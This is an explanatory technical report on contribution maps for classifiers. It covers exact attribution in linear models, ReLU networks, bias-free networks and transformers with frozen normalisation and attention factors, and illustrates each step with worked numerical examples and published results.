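# Contribution maps: splitting a classifier's output exactly among its input features

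## Contributions in a linear classifier

A classifier is a program that takes in a list of numbers, called features, and returns a label. The features may be word counts from an email and the label "spam", or the colour values of a photograph and the label "goldfinch". One colour value of one pixel is a feature, and so is one attribute of one node in a graph, such as the type of an atom in a molecule. Most classifiers first compute a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then turn the logits into probabilities. A contribution map splits one logit among the features. Each feature receives a positive or negative amount, called its contribution, and the contributions add up to the logit, apart from any constant that belongs to no feature.

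A contribution map is meant to explain a single classification. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues asked why a model predicts a particular label for one instance, and which features were most influential for that instance. Feature-selection methods only ranked features for a whole dataset, which is too coarse to answer these questions. For example, Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier to tell *Iris versicolor* from two other iris species by four measurements of each flower. Petal length and petal width mattered most, but in opposite directions for different flowers. An *Iris setosa* is labelled "not *versicolor*" because its petals are smaller, and an *Iris virginica* gets the same label because its petals are larger, so the correct explanation for one is wrong for the other.

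An explanation of this sort describes the model. Researchers use "faithfulness" for how closely it matches what the model computes, and "plausibility" for how closely it matches a botanist's judgment, or a known ground truth, about what should matter. If a model reaches the right label for a bad reason, a faithful explanation will seem implausible.

### A worked example

In a linear classifier the logit is a weighted sum. Training fixes one weight for each feature and one further constant, the bias term, which the model adds whatever the input is. With three features the logit is

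z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

Google's *Logistic regression*, a lesson in an online course, includes an exercise with convenient numbers. The bias term is 1, the weights are 2, −1 and 5, and the features have the values 0, 10 and 2. Multiplying each weight by its feature and adding the bias term gives

z = 1 + (2 × 0) + (−1 × 10) + (5 × 2) = 1 + 0 − 10 + 10 = 1

With two classes, a single logit z is enough, and the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts it into the probability of the positive class. For example, a spam filter that computes z = 1 for an email gives it a 73.1% probability of being spam.

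The contributions are 0, −10 and 10. Together with the bias term they sum to the logit, so the split is exact (many papers write "complete"). The weights alone are a poor guide to the contributions. The weight of x₁ is twice the size of the weight of x₂, yet x₁ contributes nothing because its value for this email is 0. The weight of x₂ is the smallest of all, but its contribution ties for the largest in magnitude. The logit is only 1 because the two large contributions cancel each other.

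Even a linear classifier can give a large weight to a feature that carries no information about the label by itself, if that feature helps cancel noise in another. Such a feature is called a suppressor variable, and splitting the output exactly does not correct its weight.

Contribution maps split the logit, although most users care about the probability, because a feature's effect on the probability depends on the values of the other features. Setting x₂ to zero raises the logit from 1 to 11 and the probability from 0.731 to 0.99998, a gain of about 0.27. Setting x₃ to zero instead lowers the logit to −9 and the probability to about 0.0001, a loss of 0.73. The contributions of x₂ and x₃ to the logit are equal and opposite, but their effects on the probability differ by a factor of nearly three because the sigmoid flattens out near 0 and 1. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, so a contribution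 of 10 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, about 22,000, whatever values the other features have.

People often read the weights as an explanation, which is reasonable for some purposes. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference between weights and contributions with a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. Someone deciding where to put the next dollar needs the weights, which favour x₂ by nearly ten to one. But suppose the person has put $100,000 into x₁ and $1,000 into x₂. Then x₁ contributes $105,000 of the predicted $115,000 and x₂ only $10,000, so the order reverses.

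Ancona and colleagues call the weights a local attribution, because they describe the effect of a tiny change to the actual input, and the products a global attribution, because they describe the effect of having the feature at all. The explanations that Baehrens and colleagues computed for their irises are local, because they are slopes of the class probability. In a linear classifier, these slopes would point in the same direction for every input, so no linear classifier on those four measurements could treat both small and large petals as evidence against *versicolor*.

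### Four routes to the same number

In the spam example, there are four ways to calculate how much of the logit belongs to a feature. The simplest is to read the feature's term off the formula. The second is the contribution, which is the weight the model applies to this input times the feature's value. The third is the removal effect, which is the original logit minus the logit the model gives when the feature is set to zero. The fourth is Gradient × Input, which is the rate at which the logit changes as the feature changes, times the feature's value.

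| Feature | Value | Term in the formula | Contribution (weight × value) | Logit with the feature at 0 | Removal effect | Gradient × Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 0 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 2 × 0 = 0 |
| x₂ | 10 | −10 | −1 × 10 = −10 | 11 | 1 − 11 = −10 | −1 × 10 = −10 |
| x₃ | 2 | 10 | 5 × 2 = 10 | −9 | 1 − (−9) = 10 | 5 × 2 = 10 |

The agreement holds for any weights and feature values. Setting one feature to zero leaves the bias and all the other terms unchanged, so they cancel in the subtraction and only weight times value remains. The slope with respect to a feature equals its weight at every point, so Gradient × Input also gives weight times value. Ancona and colleagues prove the equivalence and extend it to three other common attribution methods. One of them is Integrated Gradients, which averages the slope along a straight line from a reference input to the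 actual one. A linear classifier's slope is constant, so averaging does not change it.

Contributions in a linear model also add up over groups of features. Setting both x₂ and x₃ to zero leaves the logit at 1, and this change of 0 is the sum of their contributions, −10 and 10. Ancona and colleagues turned this property into a test for trained networks. For each input, they removed a hundred random sets of features of each size and measured how well the summed attributions correlated with the change in the output. For a shallow network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, all the attribution methods agreed and the correlation was at its maximum for almost every set size. This means that each word contributed about the same amount whatever the words around it. A recurrent network, which reads the words in order, reached the same accuracy of 87.3% on the reviews, but Integrated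 Gradients and another method no longer agreed. Some neural networks are therefore close to linear on the task they perform, but accuracy alone doesn't show which ones are.

### Zero as the baseline

A trained model cannot run with a feature missing, so the removal effect needs a value that stands for absence. That value is the baseline. More generally, a baseline is a whole reference input against which contributions count. The table uses zero for every feature, and Gradient × Input uses zero implicitly, as Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, point out. For any other baseline, Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, give what they regard as the canonical definition for a linear model:

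contribution of feature i = wᵢ × (xᵢ − baselineᵢ)

These amounts sum to the output minus the output at the baseline. The bias term is part of both outputs and drops out.

Suppose a typical email in the spam example has feature values 1, 10 and 1, and we use these as the baseline. The contributions become −2, 0 and 5. They sum to 3, the difference between the actual email's logit of 1 and the typical email's logit of −2. The contribution of x₂ changes from −10 to 0 because 10 is an ordinary value for it, while x₁ now has a contribution even though its value is 0.

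Both sets of numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Koenen and Wright explain that with a zero baseline, the number is the feature's contribution to the prediction, while with the average as the baseline, it is the feature's effect relative to that of its average value. One variable in their simulated data has a mean of 2 and a weight of 1, so its average contribution is 2 with the zero baseline and 0 with the mean baseline. A feature can therefore look important with one baseline and irrelevant with another, even though the model is the same.

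Zero is still the usual baseline. In many networks an all-zero input produces an output near zero, which makes it a fairly neutral starting point, but Ancona and colleagues admit that the choice is arbitrary. The meaning of zero depends on how the data is encoded. In their experiments on handwritten digits, they scaled the images so that the background was −1 and the pen strokes were 1, which made zero a mid-grey that belongs to neither. A feature whose real value equals the baseline also looks exactly like a missing one. In the table, x₁ contributes 0 even though it may contain real information, namely that some word does not occur in the email.

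### The contribution map

The contribution map is the list of all contributions to one logit. Its definition uses the element-wise product, written ⊙, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and gives a list of the same length. In the spam example, (2, −1, 5) ⊙ (0, 10, 2) = (0, −10, 10). In general,

s(x) = w(x) ⊙ x

where x is the list of features and w(x) is the list of weights that the model applies to that particular x. In a linear classifier w(x) is the same for every input. The notation allows for deep networks, whose weights change from input to input and therefore go by the name of dynamic weights. If there are more than two classes, each class has its own list of weights. These lists form the rows of a matrix W(x), the logits are W(x)x, and each row gives a separate map. A map for an image has one entry for every colour value, so researchers usually add up the entries at each pixel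 and draw the result as a heatmap, often with red for positive contributions and blue for negative ones.

The name "contribution map" comes from Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), who in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications* built image classifiers whose maps sum to the class logit. They modelled these on the linear classifier, where the contribution of every input dimension, which they call "the weighted input", is explicit. The name is still in use. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026) apply the same formula to graph classifiers in *B-cos GNNs*, and *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) uses the term for an element-wise product of the input and the output's sensitivity to it, traced through selected units inside the network. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) uses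 it for a different quantity, how much each region of an image adds to a correlation score. Many other authors call the general idea an "attribution map".

### Where the four quantities separate

Replacing the term 5x₃ in the spam example with 2.5x₃² breaks the agreement. At x₃ = 2 the new term is also 10, so the logit, the probability and the removal effect do not change. But the slope there is now 10, so Gradient × Input is 20. The Gradient × Input values and the bias term then sum to 11, although the logit is 1. Writing the term as (2.5x₃) × x₃ and treating the bracket as the weight restores an exact split. The weight is then 5 for this input and the contribution is 10, but the weight now depends on the feature it multiplies.

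Products of different features are harder to split. Butler and colleagues use the function 3x₁x₂ as their standard example of an interaction. If both features equal 1, the output is 3, and setting either feature to zero reduces it to 0. The two removal effects therefore sum to 6, twice the output, and the formula has no term that belongs to x₁ or x₂ alone. A single number per feature cannot match both the effect of removing each feature separately and the effect of removing them together.

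Deep networks contain many such curves and products, so their formulas have no separate term for each feature. The removal effect and Gradient × Input are still easy to compute, but they generally differ. The contribution can still be written as the feature times a dynamic weight, and some researchers train networks so that these weights resemble the input they multiply. The rest of this report examines what happens to each of the four quantities in a nonlinear network.

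## How a deep network's output becomes a weighted sum of its inputs

A deep network computes its output in stages called layers. A typical layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of trained weights, adds a bias to each result, and then applies a nonlinear step, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The results go to the next layer, and the last layer produces the logits. Without the nonlinear steps, the network would be a linear classifier, because multiplying by several fixed matrices in turn is the same as multiplying once by their product. The nonlinear steps make the matrices change from input to input, but for any single input, a product of matrices still turns the features into the logits.

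Groß and colleagues define the property behind this. A function f has dynamic linearity if

f(x) = W(x)x

where the matrix W(x) depends only on the input x and the trained parameters. The condition is weak. W(x) can change in any way from one input to the next, so f itself can be highly curved. Many different matrices also give the same product W(x)x, so the equation alone doesn't determine the contributions (the next section but one deals with this freedom). The definition is useful because most common layers have an obvious candidate for W(x).

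### From one layer to the whole network

The most common nonlinear step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes relu(z) = max(0, z). *FaCT* (2025), a paper on tracing concepts through image classifiers, treats it as multiplication by a gate that depends on the input. The gate is 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise, so relu(z) = gate × z. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each small group, is also multiplication by a matrix that depends on the input. Each row of the matrix handles one group and has a single 1, at the position of the largest number. Convolutions, which slide a small filter across an image, are ordinary matrix multiplications in which many of the matrix's entries are zero and the others repeat. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) extends this treatment to attention and normalisation.

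Stacking such layers preserves the property. Let a₁ be the output of the first layer, a₂ the output of the second, and so on. Then

a₁ = W₁(x)x

a₂ = W₂(a₁)a₁ = W₂(a₁)W₁(x)x

The matrix W₂ depends on a₁, but a₁ depends only on x, so the product W₂(a₁)W₁(x) depends only on x as well. Repeating the step for all L layers gives

output = W_L(a_{L−1}) ⋯ W₂(a₁)W₁(x)x = W(x)x

This completes the proof, which involves no approximation. The same argument works between any two layers, so every unit inside the network has its own contribution map, as Böhle and colleagues point out. Groß and colleagues show that weighted sums also preserve the property. This covers graph networks that add up the messages from neighbouring nodes, and skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If the layer's matrix is W(x), the matrix with the skip connection is W(x) plus the identity matrix.

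### A ReLU network by hand

Take a network with two features, three hidden units and no biases:

h₁ = relu(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = relu(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = relu(x₁ + x₂)

output = 2h₁ + 5h₂ + h₃

At x = (2, 1) the hidden units equal 1, 0 and 3, so the output is 2 + 0 + 3 = 5. The second unit is off and adds nothing. The other two pass on their sums unchanged, so the output is 2(x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂) = 3x₁ − x₂. The dynamic weights are therefore (3, −1), and the contributions are 3 × 2 = 6 and −1 × 1 = −1, which sum to the output of 5.

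At x = (1, 2), the first unit is off and the second is on, so the formula becomes 5(x₂ − x₁) + (x₁ + x₂) = −4x₁ + 6x₂. Both weights have changed sign.

| Input | h₁, h₂, h₃ | Output | Dynamic weights | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1, 0, 3 | 5 | (3, −1) | 6, −1 |
| (1, 2) | 0, 1, 3 | 8 | (−4, 6) | −4, 12 |

The trained weights are the same in both rows, and only the set of active units differs. *Switched linear projections for neural network interpretability* (Szymanski, McCane and Atkinson, 2019) describes the inactive units as temporarily dead. Deleting them does not change the output for this input, and it leaves a chain of linear steps.

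The weights (3, −1) apply at (2, 1) and at every other input with the same active units. For positive features, these are the inputs where x₁ is larger than x₂. At (3, 1), for instance, the weights give 9 − 1 = 8, the correct output. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning it divides the input space into regions and applies one linear formula in each.

Within a region, small changes in the input do not change the gates, so the slope of the output with respect to a feature is that feature's dynamic weight. Szymanski and colleagues derive this as a corollary of their decomposition. In a ReLU network, Gradient × Input therefore equals the contribution. Users can compute it with the programs that train networks, which already compute slopes.

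An exact map can still be hard to interpret. Groß and colleagues note that the dynamic weights of a ReLU network do not, in general, resemble the input patterns that the network responds to. B-cos layers, covered later in this report, are meant to solve this problem.

### One backward pass gives one row

Writing out all the layer matrices would be impractical. In the image classifier VGG-16, the first layer turns about 150,000 colour values into 3.2 million numbers, so its matrix would have nearly 500 billion entries, most of them zero. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes slopes during training, avoids writing them out by multiplying in the opposite order, starting at one output and carrying a single list of numbers back through the layers.

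In the worked example at (2, 1), the backward pass starts with the number 1 at the output. Multiplying by the output weights gives (2, 5, 1), one number for each hidden unit. Multiplying by the gates, which are 1, 0 and 1, gives (2, 0, 1). The last step multiplies each of these numbers by the weights of its hidden unit and adds the results:

2 × (1, −1) + 0 × (−1, 1) + 1 × (1, 1) = (3, −1)

This list is the row of W(x) that belongs to the output. Multiplying it element-wise by the input gives the contribution map, (6, −1).

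Computing every row for a classifier with a thousand classes would take a thousand backward passes, one per class, but explaining why the network preferred one class takes a single pass. To see why the network chose "goldfinch" over "canary", a user can also start the pass with 1 at the goldfinch logit and −1 at the canary logit, which gives a map of the difference between them.

### What the biases add

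Most networks have biases, so the contributions no longer sum to the output. Suppose the third hidden unit in the example has a bias of −1, so that h₃ = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1). At (2, 1) it equals 2 instead of 3, and the output falls from 5 to 4. The same units are active, so the dynamic weights are still (3, −1) and the contributions 6 and −1. These sum to 5, and the remaining −1 comes from the bias rather than from either feature.

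Unlike the bias term of a linear classifier, a bias inside a deep network affects the output only when its unit is active, and all the later layers multiply it. At (0.5, 0.25), the third unit of the example is off because 0.75 − 1 is negative, so its bias does not affect the output. The contributions of 1 and −0.5 again sum to the output of 0.5. The remainder is therefore 0 for this input, while it is −1 for another.

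Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, give an identity that accounts for every bias in a ReLU network:

f(x) = ∇ₓf · x + ∇_b f · b

Here ∇ₓf is the list of slopes with respect to the features, b is the list of all the biases in the network, and ∇_b f is the list of slopes with respect to those biases. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. In the example, the first part is 5. The slope with respect to the bias is 1 because the unit is active and its output weight is 1. The second part is therefore 1 × (−1) = −1, and the total is 4.

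The proof uses the standard trick of treating each bias b as an extra input that always equals 1 and has weight b. The network then has a longer input and no biases, and its contributions sum to the output exactly. Some of these contributions belong to real features and the others to the artificial inputs, and the identity separates the two groups. Srinivas and Fleuret want to report both groups, partly because they prove that a map over the features alone cannot in general be both exact and constant within a linear region.

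The list b has to include constants that nobody calls biases. Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which rescales the activity of each unit by averages collected during training. In a trained network, it turns a number z into

γ(z − μ)/σ + β = (γ/σ)z + (β − γμ/σ)

where μ and σ are the stored average and spread, and γ and β are trained parameters. Only β appears in the network's list of biases, but γμ/σ is just as constant and belongs to no feature either. Srinivas and Fleuret call such terms implicit biases, and they observed that in practical networks these are often much larger than the explicit ones. Smooth activation functions produce implicit biases as well. A straight line that touches the curve at the current value of z usually misses the origin, and its height at zero is a constant that the slope does not account for. For ReLU this constant is zero.

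Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, measured how much image classifiers depend on these constants by setting the biases to zero in more than 20 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. This ruined the networks with batch normalisation, but only one of the others lost more than 1% in performance.

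The missing constants, or biases, also affect the maps. Given a photograph of a gazelle, the classifier ResNet-50 gave the class "gazelle" a logit of 18.3, but the contributions of the pixels and of the units at later layers summed to very different values, many of them negative. Grabska-Barwińska then gradually reduced the biases to zero while retraining the network, which recovered more than 99% of its performance. The new version gave a logit of 20.2, and the contributions at every layer summed to this value.

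Szymanski and colleagues keep the biases but divide their effect among the features. For a given input, their baseline is the nearest point where the local linear formula equals zero. In the example, the formula is 3x₁ − x₂ − 1 and the nearest such point to (2, 1) is (0.8, 1.4). The contributions become 3 × 1.2 = 3.6 and −1 × (−0.4) = 0.4, which sum to the output of 4. But with this baseline, each feature receives a share of the output proportional to its squared weight, so every contribution has the same sign as the output. The contribution of x₂ is therefore no longer negative, even though increasing x₂ still lowers the output.

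### Networks that scale with their input

Leaving out the biases from the start has a further consequence. Doubling the input of the bias-free example from (2, 1) to (4, 2) doubles every hidden unit and raises the output from 5 to 10. The same happens in any bias-free ReLU network, because each layer passes a positive factor through unchanged. Multiplying by a matrix does so, relu(kz) equals k × relu(z) for any positive k, and max pooling still picks the same number after all the candidates have doubled. Therefore

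f(kx) = k f(x) for every k > 0

A single bias breaks this rule. With the bias of −1, the output at (4, 2) is 9, which is not twice 4.

Srinivas and Fleuret use the scaling rule to prove that Gradient × Input is exact without looking inside the network. If the whole input grows by a tiny fraction ε, the scaling rule implies that the output grows by ε × f(x). The output's growth also equals ε times the sum, over all features, of each feature multiplied by its slope. These two amounts must be equal, so the sum equals f(x).

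The rule also connects Gradient × Input to Integrated Gradients, the method from the previous section that averages slopes along a straight line. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced this method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* because the slope at the input itself can be misleading. Their example is a one-feature network that computes 1 − relu(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so Gradient × Input assigns the feature a contribution of zero, although changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

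Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline x′ and takes the slope at every point on the way to x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average slope with respect to feature i as α goes from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the input). In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the feature a contribution of 1. The full-gradient identity also accounts for the output of 1, but it assigns all of it to the formula's leading constant, which is a bias, and none to the feature.

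The contributions from Integrated Gradients always sum to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the outputs at the input x and the baseline x′, because adding up slopes along a path recovers the total change. If the output at the baseline is close to zero, as Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, the contributions divide up the output itself. The drawback is the amount of computation, since a computer can only approximate the integral, which usually takes 20 to 300 slope calculations.

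Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove that Integrated Gradients needs only one gradient evaluation if the network has no biases and the baseline is zero. Every point on the line from the baseline to the input is then a scaled-down copy of the input. Scaling does not change which units are active, so the gradient is the same all along the line. Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along this line, therefore gives the same map as Gradient × Input.

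In the worked example, the bias makes Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input give different contributions. On the way from (0, 0) to (2, 1), the third unit stays off for the first third of the line, where the slopes are (2, −2), and then switches on, which changes them to (3, −1). Integrated Gradients averages the slopes along the line and gives contributions of about 5.33 and −1.33, which sum to the output of 4. Gradient × Input gives 6 and −1, which sum to 5 and leave a remainder of −1.

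Hesse and colleagues prove more generally that if multiplying the input by any positive factor α multiplies the output by αᵏ, then Integrated Gradients equals Gradient × Input divided by k. The function 3x₁x₂ from the previous section has k = 2. When both features equal 1, Gradient × Input gives 3 to each, which adds up to twice the output, while Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 to each.

To test how much the biases matter, Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers on ImageNet with and without them. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct label has one of the network's five highest logits.

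| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without biases | Difference between the two maps, with biases | Difference between the two maps, without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

In the ordinary networks, the two methods disagree almost completely. Without biases, they agree up to the error in approximating the integral, and accuracy falls by at most 1.44 percentage points. This is consistent with Grabska-Barwińska's finding that zeroing the biases ruins many networks, because a network that has learned to use biases depends on them. Networks trained without biases, or retrained as the biases shrink, usually learn another solution.

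A bias-free network always outputs zero for an all-zero input, which Hesse and colleagues admit may be a problem for some tasks. But reducing a photograph's contrast by multiplying all its values by the same factor cannot change how the network ranks the classes. The accuracy of the ordinary AlexNet dropped sharply as the contrast fell, while that of the bias-free version stayed the same.

### Freezing part of the calculation

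Most language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding, and these numbers are the model's input features. Many language models with public weights have no biases in their linear layers, but Gradient × Input still fails on them because they use normalisation, gated activations and attention, whose outputs do not scale in proportion to their inputs.

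*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) shows how to obtain an exact split anyway. Each of the three operations is a product of two factors that both depend on the operation's input, one of them linearly. Golden holds the other factor constant, at its value for the current input, when computing slopes. In software this takes a single command, usually called "detach", which affects only the backward pass and not the model's output.

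Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the model from becoming too large or too small. Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, does this by dividing a list of numbers by its root mean square, a measure of the list's overall size. The root mean square of (1, 7) is √((1 + 49)/2) = 5, so the result is (0.2, 1.4). Doubling the list also doubles the root mean square, so the result stays the same. A small step in the direction of the input therefore has no effect, and multiplying the true slopes by the inputs and summing the products for each output gives (0, 0) instead of (0.2, 1.4). Freezing the denominator at 5 makes the operation a multiplication by 1/5, which gives the correct result.

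Some networks use gated activations instead of ReLU. One of them, Swish, multiplies its input by a smooth gate between 0 and 1, so that Swish(z) = z × sigmoid(βz). With β = 1 and z = 2, the gate is about 0.88 and the output is 1.76. Freezing the gate, which means treating it as a constant, gives a weight of 0.88 and a contribution of 1.76, equal to the output. Using the true slope as the weight would give 2.18, because the slope is about 1.09 and includes the effect of the gate opening further as z increases. ReLU needs no freezing because its gate is already constant on either side of zero. Freezing also works for GELU, the activation function in Google's Gemma 3, and for SwiGLU in Llama 3, where the gate comes from a separate calculation on the same input.

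Attention moves information between tokens. At each position, the model computes a set of attention weights that sum to 1 and uses them to average lists of numbers, called values, from the positions it can attend to. The values are linear in the input, but the attention weights depend on it nonlinearly, because the model computes them by comparing two other lists, called queries and keys, and applying a function called softmax. Golden treats the attention weights as constants. If they are 0.75 for one token and 0.25 for another, the output is 0.75 times the first token's value plus 0.25 times the second's, and each token receives credit for its own term. A token that influences the attention weights, but whose value contributes little to the output, therefore receives hardly any credit.

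The idea is older than its use in large language models. Golden credits Mohan and colleagues, who applied it in 2019 to the normalisation layers of image-denoising networks, and Elhage and colleagues, who froze the attention weights of small attention-only transformers in 2021. *HiLRP* (2026) applies the idea to image transformers. It detaches the normalisation denominators, the gates and the attention weights, then computes Gradient × Input with one backward pass. Its algorithm first checks every normalisation layer and stops if one is still unfrozen. This check is sensible because an unfrozen layer would make the map wrong while the model's output still looked normal.

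*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) freezes the same three kinds of operation to measure how much one internal feature of a language model contributes to another in a later layer. *Playing the network backward* (2026) also freezes the attention weights, and contrasts this with AttnLRP, a rival method that sends part of the credit back through the softmax to the queries and keys. The contribution map therefore depends on which factors one chooses to freeze.

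### A language model as one matrix per token

With these factors frozen, the slopes of a language model form what Golden calls the detached Jacobian. A Jacobian is the matrix of all slopes of a function's outputs with respect to its inputs. The detached version has one matrix for each token, and multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding up the results gives the model's output:

y = J₁⁺x₁ + J₂⁺x₂ + ⋯ + Jₖ⁺xₖ

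Here y is the output embedding, a list of numbers from which the model predicts the next token. In Llama 3.2 3B, each embedding has 3,072 entries, so each matrix is 3,072 by 3,072. Another fixed matrix turns y into one logit per token in the vocabulary, so an exact split of y also gives an exact split of every logit.

Golden tested the formula on models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families with up to 14 billion parameters. In 64-bit arithmetic, the relative error of the reconstruction was below 10⁻¹³. The formula is an algebraic identity, and one would expect an error this small from rounding over many layers. The ordinary Jacobian of the same models gave a result far from the output.

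Computing all the matrices for a text of eight tokens took about 10 seconds for Llama 3.2 3B and 20 seconds for Qwen 3 14B. The computation is slow because it produces a row for every entry of the output embedding. The map for one logit needs only one backward pass.

Golden used singular value decomposition to break each matrix into a sum of simple parts. Each part measures how much of one pattern is present in the input and adds a proportional amount of another pattern to the output. A few parts accounted for most of each matrix. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts the word "most". The strongest output patterns corresponded to words such as "most" and "first", and the input patterns to words such as "bridge" and "Marin", although some had no clear connection to the text.

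Golden also took the matrices that an intermediate layer of Qwen 3 8B produced for "The Golden Gate" and mixed their effect into the model's processing of "Here is a painting of the". The model continued with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". Similar interventions worked in one Llama and one Gemma model. This suggests that the matrices carry some of the meaning of the text they came from, but these were pilot results with one example per model.

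Weights that reconstruct the output exactly at one input may not do so at another. In a bias-free ReLU network, the dynamic weights hold throughout a region, as (3, −1) did for both (2, 1) and (3, 1). The frozen factors of a transformer change continuously, so there is no such region. In the normalisation example, the frozen factor of 1/5 is correct for (1, 7), but for (2, 14) it gives (0.4, 2.8), twice the true result. Golden therefore describes language models as "pointwise" rather than piecewise linear, and finds that the matrices are extremely different even for nearby inputs.

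Golden considers this less serious for text than for images, because real text consists of whole tokens, with no valid inputs between their embeddings. But replacing or deleting even one token changes the input, and the model has a different set of matrices for each input.

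## What one entry of a contribution map says

Each entry of a contribution map belongs to one feature, one output and one input. In the ReLU network of the previous section, x₁ had the value 2 and the dynamic weight 3 at the input (2, 1), so it contributed 6 to an output of 5. That entry applies only to that input, since the entry for x₁ at (1, 2) was −4. It also doesn't predict what the network would do without x₁, because setting x₁ to zero would raise the output from 5 to 6.

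The entry for x₂ was −1, so x₁ alone contributed 120% of the output. Whenever a map has negative entries and sums to a positive output, the positive entries add up to more than the output, so reading an entry as a percentage share is risky.

An entry also contains less information than the weight and the value do separately. A zero entry can come from a zero weight or, as for x₁ in the spam example, from a zero value. *B-cos Networks* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2022) shows both weights and contributions for its image classifiers. Its colour pictures display the weights, and the object often stands out in roughly its real colours. The contributions only determine which pixels appear.

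### Sign and unit

A positive entry means the feature raised the output, and a negative entry means the feature lowered it. The sign depends on both the weight and the feature value, so two negatives give a positive entry. This is common with photographs because many programs first subtract the average colour, which makes about half the values negative.

Böhle and colleagues give an example of negative contributions in a classifier for handwritten digits. The classifier gave a negative weight to an extended stroke at the top of a 3 and labelled the digit a 5. The negative entries explain why the logit for "3" was low, but they don't by themselves explain why the classifier chose "5" over the other digits.

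The balance of positive and negative entries depends partly on how the designers set up the training. A classifier can use features that are evidence for the right class, or features that are evidence against all the wrong ones. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, wanted positive evidence. Their networks add a constant of log(1/(C − 1)) to each logit, where C is the number of classes, and then apply a sigmoid to each result separately to get a probability. With 1,000 classes the constant is about −6.9. If the contributions to a class sum to zero, it gets a probability of 1 in 1,000, which adds almost nothing to the training loss if the class is wrong. The right class needs contributions that sum to about 6.9 to reach 50%.

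On ImageNet, some networks still tended to rely on negative evidence, so Böhle and colleagues also changed the target probability for the wrong classes from 0 to 1/C. A network reaches this target exactly when the contributions to a wrong class sum to zero. A map with little negative evidence may therefore reflect this choice of target as much as the content of the photograph.

If a contribution map splits the final logit, its entries are in the same unit as the logit, which is the logarithm of the odds when each class has its own sigmoid. In their 2021 networks, Böhle and colleagues divided the output by a fixed constant before applying the sigmoid. The constant was 1,000 for one network and 6,400 for another, so an entry of 1,000 in a map of the undivided output equals one logit unit in the first network and about 0.16 in the second. This makes it hard to compare maps from different models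 by the size of their entries.

In the spam example, the effect of a contribution on the probability depended on the other features. In most classifiers with several classes, it also depends on the other logits, because the softmax function divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of the exponentials for all classes. Suppose the contributions for "goldfinch" sum to 7. If the only other class has a logit of 3, the probability of "goldfinch" is 98.2%, but if that logit is 11, the probability is 1.8%. The map for "goldfinch" can be the same in both cases. If the classifier instead applies a separate sigmoid to each logit, the other logits don't affect the probability, but the probabilities need not sum to 1, so two classes can each have 90%.

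### Adding entries together

Heatmaps of photographs usually show the sum of the red, green and blue entries at each pixel. Groß and colleagues likewise add up the entries for the attributes of each node in a graph. *B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) builds text classifiers and adds up the entries for all the numbers in a token's embedding. These sums are legitimate because all entries have the same unit, and the totals still add up to the logit.

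Positive and negative entries can cancel when a pixel's colour entries are added together. For example, an orange pixel might have the colour values 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. If the weights are 5, −6 and 1, the entries are 4, −3 and 0.2, which sum to 1.2. If the weights are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the entries are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, which also sum to 1.2. The heatmap looks the same in both cases, although the classifier responds strongly to the pixel's hue in the first and weakly to all three colours in the second. Discarding the negative entries before adding would give 4.2 in the first case and 1.2 in the second, so it also matters whether they are discarded before or after adding.

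For text, adding up a token's entries loses little information, because a single number in an embedding usually has no meaning of its own. Rotating the coordinate system of the embeddings, and the weights with it, would change the individual entries but not the model's output or the sum for each token, because rotation preserves the dot product of two vectors.

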